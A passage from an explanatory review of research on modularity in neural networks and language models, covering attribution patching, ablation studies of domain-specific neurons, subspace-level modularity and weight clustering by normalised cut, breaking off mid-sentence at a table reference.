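Modules can also form without a task. Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, modelled grid cells, neurons in the brain that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Grid cells form a few modules, each with its own spacing. In the model, a property of the neurons changes smoothly along a strip of tissue, and neurons interact only with their neighbours. Two kinds of local interaction together permit only certain spacings. As the property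 changes along the strip, the spacing stays constant for a stretch and then jumps to the next permitted value. This mechanism requires neurons to have neighbours, which a transformer's neurons lack, since reordering them within a layer, together with their weights, doesn't change the output.

### The activation function

The choice of activation function can matter as much as the task. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals, such as remembering a direction or comparing two stimuli. Networks with ReLU units, or with a smoothed version of ReLU called softplus, developed clusters of units, each active in its own subset of the tasks. Networks with tanh units, whose output runs from −1 to 1, generally did not, although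 they learned the same tasks.

A likely reason is that a ReLU unit outputs zero throughout a task if its weighted input is always negative there. Training on that task then doesn't change the unit's weights, so it can specialise in other tasks. A tanh unit outputs zero only when its weighted input is exactly zero, so it almost always contributes something. ReLU also prevents the format from being rotated freely, because it acts on each unit separately.

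### The case that gradient descent produces tangles

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce badly organised networks, even when they perform perfectly. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, which resembles clean modular software.

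Their evidence compares pairs of networks with the same output. Each network draws a picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. The outputs for all possible inputs form an image, and so does the activity of each neuron, so the whole computation can be seen. One network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors selected images they liked, without having to aim at a particular picture. The software bred the networks behind those images, adding neurons and connections over the generations. Kumar and colleagues converted a Picbreeder network that draws a skull into a standard layered form, reset its weights to random values, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

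The two skulls look identical. In the evolved Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the activity patterns are irregular patches, and symmetry seems to appear only in the last layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, whereas changing single weights in the trained network distorts the picture without any recognisable pattern.

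Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network was just as orderly in a rotated set of directions, as the freedom to choose a format would allow. The disorder remained when they looked at the directions of greatest variation instead of single neurons, and when they moved the weights in random directions. They examined only three pictures in depth, though, and a network trained on one picture is under much less pressure to learn a general rule than a network trained on many. They suggest testing networks that draw two, four or eight skulls, and they leave open whether more examples would unify the representation.

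They trace the difference largely to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical before they looked like faces, and looked like faces before they looked like skulls. Each step reused what the previous one had built, much as Hora reuses a finished subassembly. The network trained by gradient descent learned the final image directly, and learned its two sides separately. Replacing gradient descent with evolution would not be enough to fix this, since an earlier experiment that evolved networks towards a fixed Picbreeder image, with no people guiding the search, produced more bloated networks than the originals.

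The evidence for language models is more indirect. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave 10 as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese in all three trials. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as two separate adding mechanisms. But a single mechanism would make the same mistake if it received badly encoded numbers in the second case, and GPT-4 no longer makes it. Studies that looked inside networks give better support for separate mechanisms. A transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules, some tied to particular squares. One of Anthropic's Claude models added 36 and 59 partly by a rule of thumb for numbers of about that size.

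*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) tested whether the difference has practical consequences. One test used the function y = |x|. A network built by hand can store the slope once for both sides, while ordinary training usually learns the sides separately. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained both kinds of network to a new slope and back, using only positive values of x, and then measured the error on negative values. The hand-built networks forgot much less, and Picbreeder networks also forgot less when tested on images. But if the new slope was too far from the old one, gradient descent broke the shared structure.

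### Replies to the hypothesis

Two replies accept the diagnosis and look for conditions under which gradient descent does better. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept part of the evolved skull network's wiring, re-randomised the other weights and retrained it. The retrained network was partly organised, with many symmetrical neurons. They then started from dense networks and repeatedly removed one of any two neurons with nearly the same activity. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Three other pruning methods did not have this effect, though they left the same number of weights, so which connections remain seems to matter more than how many.

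Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time in each network and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. A network's score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. The score peaked at a different depth for each picture and fell quickly in shallower and deeper networks. But the answer is also yes when a weight hardly affects the picture, so the score measures robustness at least as much as reuse. The symmetrical activity patterns are better evidence of organisation.

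Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, whose team includes two of the hypothesis's original proponents, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the main network's activations and reconstruct them, and added its reconstruction error to the main network's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

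In one version, the autoencoder had to compress each neuron's activity over all 65,536 pixels of a butterfly picture into two numbers. Only regular patterns can be reconstructed from so few numbers. To stop the autoencoder from adapting to irregular activity, Sheppard and colleagues updated it only on the activations it already reconstructed best. The trained butterfly networks became visibly more regular.

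They also tried the method on grokking, a delay between fitting the training examples and solving new ones. A small transformer learning division modulo 97 fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to generalise. With the added loss, the median network took about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. So gradient descent can reach regular representations without the open-ended search that Kumar and colleagues had hinted might be necessary. This doesn't contradict their claim about ordinary training, which doesn't include the added loss. The two-number version is impractical for large problems because it needs a neuron's activity over the whole range of inputs. A second version avoids this by compressing a layer's activity on one input at a time.

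Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found that transformers tended to represent separate hidden processes in separate subspaces. They trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences that five hidden processes generated together. Each of the 432 ordinary tokens stood for one combination of the processes' outputs, but the model received only the token's number. A model could track all five processes in one joint code, which varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or use a separate two-dimensional code for each, for a total of ten. Covering 95% of the variation would take 135 dimensions with the joint code and ten with separate codes. The trained transformers needed 11, and the subspaces for the different processes were nearly perpendicular. Larger models with room for the joint code also mostly used separate codes.

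Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking each factor separately lost information. Within a few hundred steps, the models still collapsed to about ten dimensions. At high noise levels, they later used more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. Gradient descent was thus biased towards separating independent factors, at least in small models on artificial data.

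The experiment shows that independent processes get separate codes, which is good evidence against entanglement. It is weaker evidence about fracture, because it doesn't test whether a network that needs the same rule in two contexts stores it once. The separation is also between subspaces of the residual stream, and the same neurons could read and write several of them, so a network could keep its messages apart without dividing into modules.

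### Which pressures act on a language model

Some of these pressures are absent from a language model's training. Interruptions don't destroy unfinished work, and a transformer's neurons have no positions, so there is no pressure to keep connections short. A brain saves energy if few neurons are active at once, and having separate neurons for separate tasks helps with that, but the usual training loss doesn't penalise active neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found largely separate sets of neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning, and concluded that specialisation doesn't require pressure to save energy.

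Han and colleagues propose interference as the cause instead. Predicting the end of a detective novel may take grammar, deduction, guesses about motives and some physics, all at once. If the codes for these overlap, they corrupt each other during processing. If the same neurons serve several kinds of reasoning, an update that improves one can damage another. Separate neurons would protect against both problems, but the paper did not test this explanation by varying the amount of interference. Perpendicular subspaces could also keep codes apart during processing, so the first problem supports separate formats as well as separate neurons. The second problem is a stronger reason for separate neurons, because it concerns the weights that each update changes.

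Sparse activation and limited capacity probably also push language models to divide into modules. These models commonly use activation functions that, like ReLU, output almost nothing for strongly negative inputs, so their neurons can be inactive on most text. Capacity is scarce if superposition is as common as its proponents think, although Béna and Goodman's results come from networks far smaller than any language model.

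The pressure from changing goals is harder to judge. One document may need arithmetic and English grammar, and the next arithmetic and French, which resembles Kashtan and Alon's goals with shared parts. But their circuits evolved for one goal at a time, and those that could switch with few changes did better. A language model trains on many documents at once, so the same weights have to work for all of them, and training doesn't reward quick switching. The mixture does give a network an incentive to share whatever the documents have in common, but whether it does may depend on timing. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model trains on calculus and arithmetic during the same period, and may build a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to reuse.

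## Finding modules by what they do

Researchers can test whether a model uses the same parts for the arithmetic in a calculus problem as for an ordinary sum. They estimate which parts of the network matter for each of many tasks, then compare the sets. If the model has a module for arithmetic, different arithmetic tasks should rely on many of the same parts, and a grammar task should rely on others. The researchers then ablate the parts that matter for one task and measure how much worse the model gets at the other tasks.

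### Scoring every neuron at once

The largest model that Han and colleagues studied has about 2.5 million neurons, so ablating them one at a time on thousands of problems would take far too long. They instead used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every neuron at once. It works on minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

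The model processes both problems, and the experimenters record the activation z of every neuron each time. They also track a quantity L, which is the model's score for the answer 101 minus its score for 102. One backward pass through the network then gives the gradient of L for every neuron, the rate at which L changes as that neuron's activation rises. The attribution of neuron i is

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{86+15} - z_i^{86+16}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

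Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2.0 on 86 + 15 and 0.5 on 86 + 16, and a gradient of 0.4. Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so replacing its activation with the one from 86 + 16 should lower L by about 0.6 and push the model towards 102. Neuron B's activation falls from 3.0 to 0, but its gradient is zero, so its attribution is zero. It responds to the changed digit without affecting the answer. Neuron C has an activation of 4.0 on both problems and a gradient of 0.4. Its attribution is also zero, even if the model can't add without it.

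Neuron C shows a limit of the method. Minimal pairs pick out the neurons that carry the difference between two problems, so they miss neurons that do the same thing for both, even though those neurons could well belong to an arithmetic module. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token of each prompt, so the scores leave out anything a neuron did at earlier tokens.

The estimate also assumes that L changes at a constant rate. As Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a neuron whose gradient happens to be near zero at its recorded activation therefore gets a low score even if it matters a lot. They reduced the problem by averaging the gradient over five points between the two inputs.

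### Four domains in six models

Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks in four domains. Eight tested language, such as subject–verb agreement, and 20 tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program prints. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an iron chain floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Each domain corresponds to a known network in the human brain, although neuroscientists have not tested many of these tasks on people. The study used six open-weight language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

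For each task, Han and colleagues added up the attributions over all the minimal pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They compared two tasks by the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The index averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone nearly reproduced the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

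A Jaccard index of 12.9% leaves a lot unshared. If two sets of n neurons have s in common, the index is J = s / (2n − s), so the shared fraction of each set is

$$\frac{s}{n} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

This gives an overlap of about 23% within a domain and 6% across domains. In a model with 1,311 selected neurons per task, a typical pair of tasks from the same domain shares about 300 of them, and a pair from different domains about 76. So more than three quarters of the neurons that matter most for one task are not selected for a typical task in the same domain. But two random selections would share only one or two neurons, so the domains are not fully separate either.

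Han and colleagues ablated the top neurons for one task while running the model on another, in all 2,070 combinations. They set the ablated neurons to the activations they would have had on the other half of the minimal pair. For example, they could take the neurons that matter for verb agreement, give the model 86 + 15, and set those neurons to their values for 86 + 16. If the model used them for addition, this would push its answer from 101 towards 102. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the neurons came from a task in the same domain and by 2.5 when they came from a different domain.

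| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

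The evidence for a module is clearest for language and weakest for social reasoning. Ablating neurons from one social task lowered scores on the other social tasks by 7.9 points, while ablating neurons from other domains lowered them by 3.7, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.146). The effects of ablating social neurons on social and non-social tasks also did not differ significantly (p = 0.074). The social tasks range from guessing emotions to judging whether an act is moral, so they may not all draw on one ability.

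The size of the drops depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Substituting activations from a problem with a different answer both removes information and misleads the model. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also set the neurons to zero or to their average values. Ablating formal reasoning neurons then lowered scores on other formal tasks by 6.2 or 8.0 points instead of 32.9. For physical reasoning, the loss with average values was only 1.8 points, against 14.9. Neurons from the same domain still did more damage than neurons from other domains in every comparison, so the separation between domains remained. But the model could still solve most problems without these neurons, which means that other neurons can do much of the same work.

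The dissociation also appeared in free-form answers when Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for days would differ from one kept at room temperature. This time they set a larger group of neurons, the top 5%, to zero. With its language neurons removed, the model gave correct physics in sentences with grammatical errors. Removing the physical reasoning neurons instead left its sentences well formed but made the physics wrong.

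The domains are less distinct when more neurons are counted. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, and ablating neurons from another domain in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance by 16.6 points instead of about 2. Chance alone would produce an overlap of only about 2.6% at this size. The domains thus differ in their most influential neurons and share many of the others. This resembles Simon's nearly decomposable systems, though Han and colleagues measured which neurons the tasks share, not how strongly the neurons interact.

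The groups also don't line up with layers. Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only language neurons were common in the early ones. Han and colleagues suggest that the early layers parse the text and the reasoning neurons process the result. If so, the language neurons' output must be in a form that neurons for several kinds of reasoning can use.

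### Ruling out shared vocabulary

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Tasks in the same domain might therefore share neurons because they share words, even if the model did no reasoning.

Han and colleagues addressed this first by repeating the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and can represent what the words mean but can't do the reasoning. They counted a minimal pair as correct only if the model preferred the right answer to both halves, which happens 25% of the time by chance. GPT-2 got 77% of the language pairs right. On reasoning, it usually preferred the same answer to both halves, so it got only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs right. Its neuron sets separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Without the language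 tasks, the sets overlapped almost as much across domains as within them.

This is evidence that vocabulary alone doesn't produce the pattern, but GPT-2 is a poor control in other ways. It is 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, and a method that looks for neurons responsible for a change of answer has little to find when the answer doesn't change. A series of models that gradually get better at the tasks would be a better test.

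The second check avoids this problem. Han and colleagues measured how similar the tasks' prompts were, using four standard methods that range from counting shared words to comparing the meanings of whole sentences. They then sorted the tasks into four groups by text similarity instead of shared neurons. The best of these groupings had an agreement score of 0.39 with the four domains, against 0.78 for the neurons. In a regression that accounted for text similarity, tasks in the same domain still had more overlap in their neurons. This effect was roughly a third as large when the regression used sentence meanings as when it used the other three methods, so similar content explains part of the overlap.

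The form of the questions could explain another part. Seven of the nine physical tasks give two solved examples followed by a third case to label. Neurons that pick a label to match the examples would appear in all seven sets, even if they have nothing to do with physics. Three social tasks also begin with two solved examples, which may be one reason the physical tasks had the highest overlap with other domains.

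### Circuits that change from one example to the next

Han and colleagues pooled their scores over all the examples of a task. Li and Subramani instead found a circuit for each example and checked whether the same parts recurred. They tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. An example's circuit consisted of the 10% of parts with the highest attributions, and a task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in the circuits of at least half of 1,000 examples. The parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks in one analysis and individual neurons in another.

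| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks contained the same parts in almost every example of a task, but those parts also appeared in the circuits for other tasks. As a result, ablating the circuit for Boolean logic hurt addition about as much as ablating the circuit for addition did. In one model, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work that every task needs. This overlap between circuits is direct evidence that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse to be modules for particular tasks.

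Removing a neuron circuit, by contrast, damaged its own task far more than other tasks, in line with Han and colleagues' results, but the circuits varied from one example to the next. In a model with 300,000 neurons, an example's circuit would contain 30,000, and only about 1,200 of those would also be in the task's circuit.

This complicates the idea of a set of "addition neurons". Adding up attributions over many examples always produces a ranked list for the task, even if 86 + 15 and 47 + 63 rely on mostly different neurons. The list would then combine narrower mechanisms rather than identify one adder that runs every time. But the two studies differ in ways that could matter. Li and Subramani's models are much smaller, and a 10% cutoff includes many neurons with little influence. The top 0.1% might recur more often, but neither study reports how often they do so across examples in a large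 model.

Li and Subramani also compared two attribution methods. Both led to the same overall conclusion, with a gap of 26.8 points for neurons under the second method. But the neuron circuits they found for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.16. So the claim that neuron circuits are specific is better supported than any list of the neurons in them.

The experiment was repeated on one model with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Circuits made of these features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

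### Other studies that find less separation

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025), Bhandari, Chen and Gao used pruning, which removes weights, to estimate how much each large block of weights in three models of the Llama 2 family contributes to performance on many question sets. They labelled each question set with the skills it requires, linked blocks that serve similar skills, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network of blocks into communities. Each community had its own mix of skills, but the skills did not group by cognitive functions such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition.

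They then trained the models further on particular skills. Training only the community of blocks that matched a skill changed the weights most, but it was not clearly more accurate than training the same number of random blocks. Training all the blocks worked best. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that large parts serve many tasks. It is weaker evidence about whether neurons specialise, because one block can hold many specialised groups of them. Further training also shows where a model can learn something new, which need not be where it already does the task.

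Another method comes from neuroscience, where researchers find the language network in a person's brain with a localiser. The localiser compares brain activity during well-formed sentences with activity during lists of non-words, according to Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle's *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models. They used a statistical test to compare the magnitude of each unit, meaning one number in the model's activations, under the two conditions, and selected the units that differed most. Ablating these units significantly impaired the models on language tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). Han and colleagues report that the results were mixed when AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for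 reasoning units in the same way.

Part of the reason may be that a localiser selects units that respond, whether or not they affect the output. Neuron B in the addition example responds strongly to the change of digit, so a localiser would select it, although it has no effect on the answer. A localiser could also miss a function when researchers apply it to the numbers in the residual stream, as Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. Single numbers in the stream have no fixed meaning, so a function could occupy a clean subspace spread thinly over all of them.

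### Modules that no single neuron reveals

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) distinguish three kinds of modularity, each less demanding than the last. In unit-level modularity, different functions use different neurons. In orthogonal modularity, they use different subspaces, which a rotation of the activations can reveal. In linear modularity, they can be separated by an invertible linear map, which can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it.

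A layer with two neurons can illustrate all three. Suppose one function depends on a number a and another on a number b. If the neurons' activations are (a, b), each function has its own neuron. If they are (a − b, a + b), both neurons mix the two numbers, but a 45-degree rotation recovers them, up to a common scale. If they are (a + b, b), no rotation recovers them, because the directions for reading a and b are not perpendicular. A linear map that subtracts the second activation from the first and keeps the second unchanged recovers both.

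To test for these kinds of modularity, Saha and colleagues look for a matrix Q that turns an activation vector into three blocks of numbers, one for function A, one for function B and a residual for everything else. Q may only reorder the neurons at the unit level, only rotate at the orthogonal level, and be any invertible matrix at the linear level, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space. They train Q so that a simple readout can perform each task from its own block. Then they set one block to zero while the network runs, convert the activations back with the inverse of Q, and measure the accuracy on both tasks. Their double dissociation index is

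$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\left(\min(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{sel}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{col}}, \Delta_2^{\mathrm{col}}),\; 0\right)$$

Here Δ^sel is the accuracy a task loses when its own block is ablated, and Δ^col is the collateral loss when the other task's block is ablated. The index is the smaller of the two Δ^sel values minus the larger of the two Δ^col values, so a strong dissociation for one task can't make up for a missing one for the other.

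One of their experiments used networks that see moving coloured dots and must report either the direction or the colour. Intact networks were 87.2% accurate on both tasks. Ablating the motion block lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion, close to guessing, and to 83.6% on colour. Ablating the colour block lowered accuracy to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the side effects 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28. Only the linear level worked here, and the index was close to zero at the other two.

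For their main test, Saha and colleagues used the kind of multi-task recurrent network in which Yang and colleagues had found clusters of specialised units with softplus activations but not with tanh. They trained the networks on 11 tasks and tried to separate two unrelated ones, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In the softplus network the index was 0.59 at the unit level, 0.73 at the orthogonal level and 0.70 at the linear level. In the tanh network it was 0.00, 0.37 and 0.47. The tanh network therefore kept the two tasks partly apart, in subspaces not aligned with individual neurons.

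Saha and colleagues did not run ablations on pretrained vision and language models. For the language models, they trained Q on sets of related sentences so that one block would reflect meaning and another grammatical structure. They then checked which sentences lay closest to a given sentence in each block. In a good meaning block, a paraphrase should lie closer than any of 70 sentences with the same grammar but a different meaning. They scored each block by how much better it did at its own task than the other block did, from 0 for no advantage to 1. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the grammar block scored 0.33 when Q could only reorder neurons, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a linear map. The meaning block scored 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66, respectively.

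These retrieval tests are closer to probes than to ablations, and the two can give different results. In the networks that judged moving dots, Saha and colleagues could predict the strength of the motion or colour signal quite well from a single direction for each, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a point.

### Could the search create the separation?

A linear map on 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so a search might find a separation that reflects the search more than the network. The rise from 0.00 to 0.37 to 0.47 is not evidence against this. Reorderings are rotations or reflections, which are all linear maps, so the best score can only stay the same or improve as the search allows more kinds of map.

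The controls are better evidence. On the networks that judged moving dots, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts had an index of 0.0009, and maps that Saha and colleagues trained on shuffled answers had 0.010. The search also failed, as it should have, when one task was a version of the other with a delay or the two tasks shared their main computation. In those cases, the index in the recurrent networks never exceeded about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. In a vision model, shuffled labels gave scores near chance. An attempt to separate an image's content from its category also failed, which is the correct result because the content determines the category.

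The search therefore doesn't produce a double dissociation for every pair of labels. Some doubt remains about the vision and language results. Some of the learned maps for vision models stretched the space about 10,000 times more in one direction than in another. Such a map can magnify tiny differences between activations, and only an ablation would show whether the rest of the network uses them. But Saha and colleagues also found good separation with less extreme maps. The largest language model they tested, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, so this work doesn't show whether the subspaces of a model with 100 billion are as separable.

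In the networks that judged moving dots, ablating the residual block lowered accuracy from 87% to about 72% on both tasks, so both relied on something besides the two specialised subspaces.

The same neurons may still serve both functions, as with the separate subspaces that Shai and colleagues found in small transformers. Saha and colleagues' result is therefore more informative about formats than about which parts of the network do the computing.

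### Searching without preset tasks

All of these studies start from tasks that people chose, so they can only find divisions that someone thought to test. Researchers have also grouped attention heads by their weights and tried to identify modules from the network's activity without specifying them in advance.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, recorded how strongly each neuron in a model responded to each of many texts. Their algorithm sorts the neurons and texts together into matching groups, favouring divisions in which each group of neurons is very active on its own group of texts and penalising very small groups. It starts from a rough grouping, then alternates between moving single neurons and single texts to the groups where they fit best, until nothing moves.

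Yu and colleagues applied the method to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some of the groups matched recognisable topics, such as programming, mathematics and writing. With 10 groups, one matched algorithmic programming, and with 20 it split into more specialised groups, such as debugging and systems programming. They also trained a classifier to identify a text's category from only the average activity of each of the 20 groups. In the largest model it was right 82% of the time, compared with 80% using groups from a standard clustering method.

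The method puts every neuron in exactly one group and returns as many groups as the researchers ask for, so it assumes that the groups are separate rather than showing it. Yu and colleagues describe putting each neuron in one group as a simplification that captures its main function. They also worked from activity alone, without ablations, and high activity on programming texts doesn't show that a model needs those neurons to program.

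Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped sparse autoencoder features that were active together on a handful of prompts into components, then intervened on them. Some components stood for concepts, such as a country, and others for relations, such as "capital city of". Ablating a component changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one made the model answer as if the question had been different. Amplifying a concept and a relation together changed both parts of the answer, so a model asked for the capital of France might instead name the main language of China.

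Most of the concept components emerged in the first layer, while the more abstract relation components were concentrated in later layers. These components are much smaller than the four domains in Han and colleagues' study, and they hold pieces of knowledge instead of abilities such as formal reasoning. A concept and a relation combine correctly when an experimenter amplifies both, which suggests that the model represents them separately and that whatever produces the answer can use many combinations of the two.

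## Finding modules in the weights, and training for them

The studies in the previous section start from tasks or texts and look for the neurons that matter for them. Researchers can also search the weights for modules without choosing a task. If a network is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, they should be able to find its groups of tightly connected neurons from the weights alone.

### Cutting a network into clusters

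Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and an edge joins any two neurons in adjacent layers, with a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them. They looked for a division of the neurons into k groups that cuts through as little edge strength as possible, and scored each division by its normalised cut, or n-cut. An earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), had used the same score:

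$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\ldots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

W(X_i, X̄_i) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X_i, and vol(X_i) adds up the strengths of all the edges at each neuron in the group, so it counts edges inside the group twice. Suppose a network has two groups, each with 9 units of strength inside it and 2 units between them. Each group has a volume of 2 × 9 + 2 = 20, so the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.1, so on average 10% of a group's connection strength leaves it. Dividing by the volume also stops the method from splitting off one weakly connected neuron, because all of that neuron's connections would leave its group.

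Trying every possible division would take far too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good division more quickly. Simon's building illustrates the method if each neuron is a cubicle and each edge is a wall that lets heat through in proportion to the edge's strength. Most temperature differences disappear quickly, and the longest-lasting ones are between weakly connected groups. Within such a group, every cubicle has about the same temperature. The algorithm calculates the k most persistent temperature patterns, which are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edge strengths. Each neuron then has a list of k temperatures, one from each pattern, and the algorithm groups neurons whose lists are similar.

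Any uneven set of weights will produce some clusters, so Filan and colleagues also clustered copies of each network in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. Their main experiments used 12 clusters, and the table gives their n-cuts divided by 12, which is the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leaves the cluster. Pruning here means removing 90% of the weights, and dropout means switching off random neurons during training.

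| Network | Trained | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Digit classifier, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Digit classifier, dropout and pruned | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| VGG-16, a photo classifier | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Inception-V3, a photo classifier | 24.2% | 24.5% |

The trained digit classifiers had lower n-cuts than all 50 of their shuffled copies in every run, so the weight distribution alone doesn't explain their clusters. But even in the most clustered classifier, about 70% of a group's connection strength goes to other groups, and Simon's definition requires those connections to be weak. Inception-V3 comes closer to meeting the definition, mainly because its designers built it from parallel branches, and its shuffled copies have n-cuts almost as low.

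Other kinds of network gave less regular results. Small convolutional networks, which process images with sliding filters, were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled copies after pruning. Penalising the absolute size of the weights should in theory keep separate paths apart, but it left the digit classifiers less clusterable than their shuffled copies, with an n-cut after pruning of 10.1 against 2.7. Some of the low scores may be artefacts, since Filan and colleagues occasionally found n-cuts near zero in networks where a few neurons were disconnected from the rest.

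They also tested what causes the clusters. In one data set, each image showed two digits side by side and the right answer was the last digit of their sum, so the network could process the halves separately and then combine the results. Networks trained on it were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks trained on pairs of the same digit. They expected that if clusters formed because different regions handle different kinds of input, a mixture of digit images and images of vertical lines would produce lower n-cuts than either kind alone. The n-cuts instead fell in between.

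In a third test, networks were trained on images of random noise with random labels. Networks that could not learn the labels did not become more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Networks that memorised 3,000 of these images became more clusterable than theirs, although random labels contain no sub-problems. Clusters therefore seem to accompany learning of any kind, and a cluster in the weights need not correspond to a part of the task.

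### Training for separate clusters

Ordinary training leaves most connection strength between groups of neurons, so several researchers have tried changing the training process. Filan and colleagues assigned each neuron one of ten labels before training, then weakened the starting weights between neurons with different labels and strengthened those between neurons with the same label. After training and pruning, the digit classifiers had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of about 8.9, with no loss of accuracy. The method worked much less well on convolutional networks.

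Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, made separation part of the training objective. They measured it one weight matrix at a time, as the share of the squared weights that connect neurons in the same cluster:

$$\text{clusterability} = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and each input has a weight of 3 to its own output and 1 to the other. If each input is clustered with its own output, the squared weights inside the clusters add up to 18 and all the squared weights add up to 20, so the clusterability is 18/20, or 0.9. A random matrix divided into k equal clusters has a clusterability of about 1/k.

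They first applied the measure to ordinary trained networks, finding the clusters with a version of spectral clustering. With two clusters, an image classifier scored about 0.6, where chance is 0.5. Clustering weights that had changed together during training worked slightly better than clustering by the weights' size, but the clusters were still highly enmeshed. The language model Pythia-70m did no better (see table).

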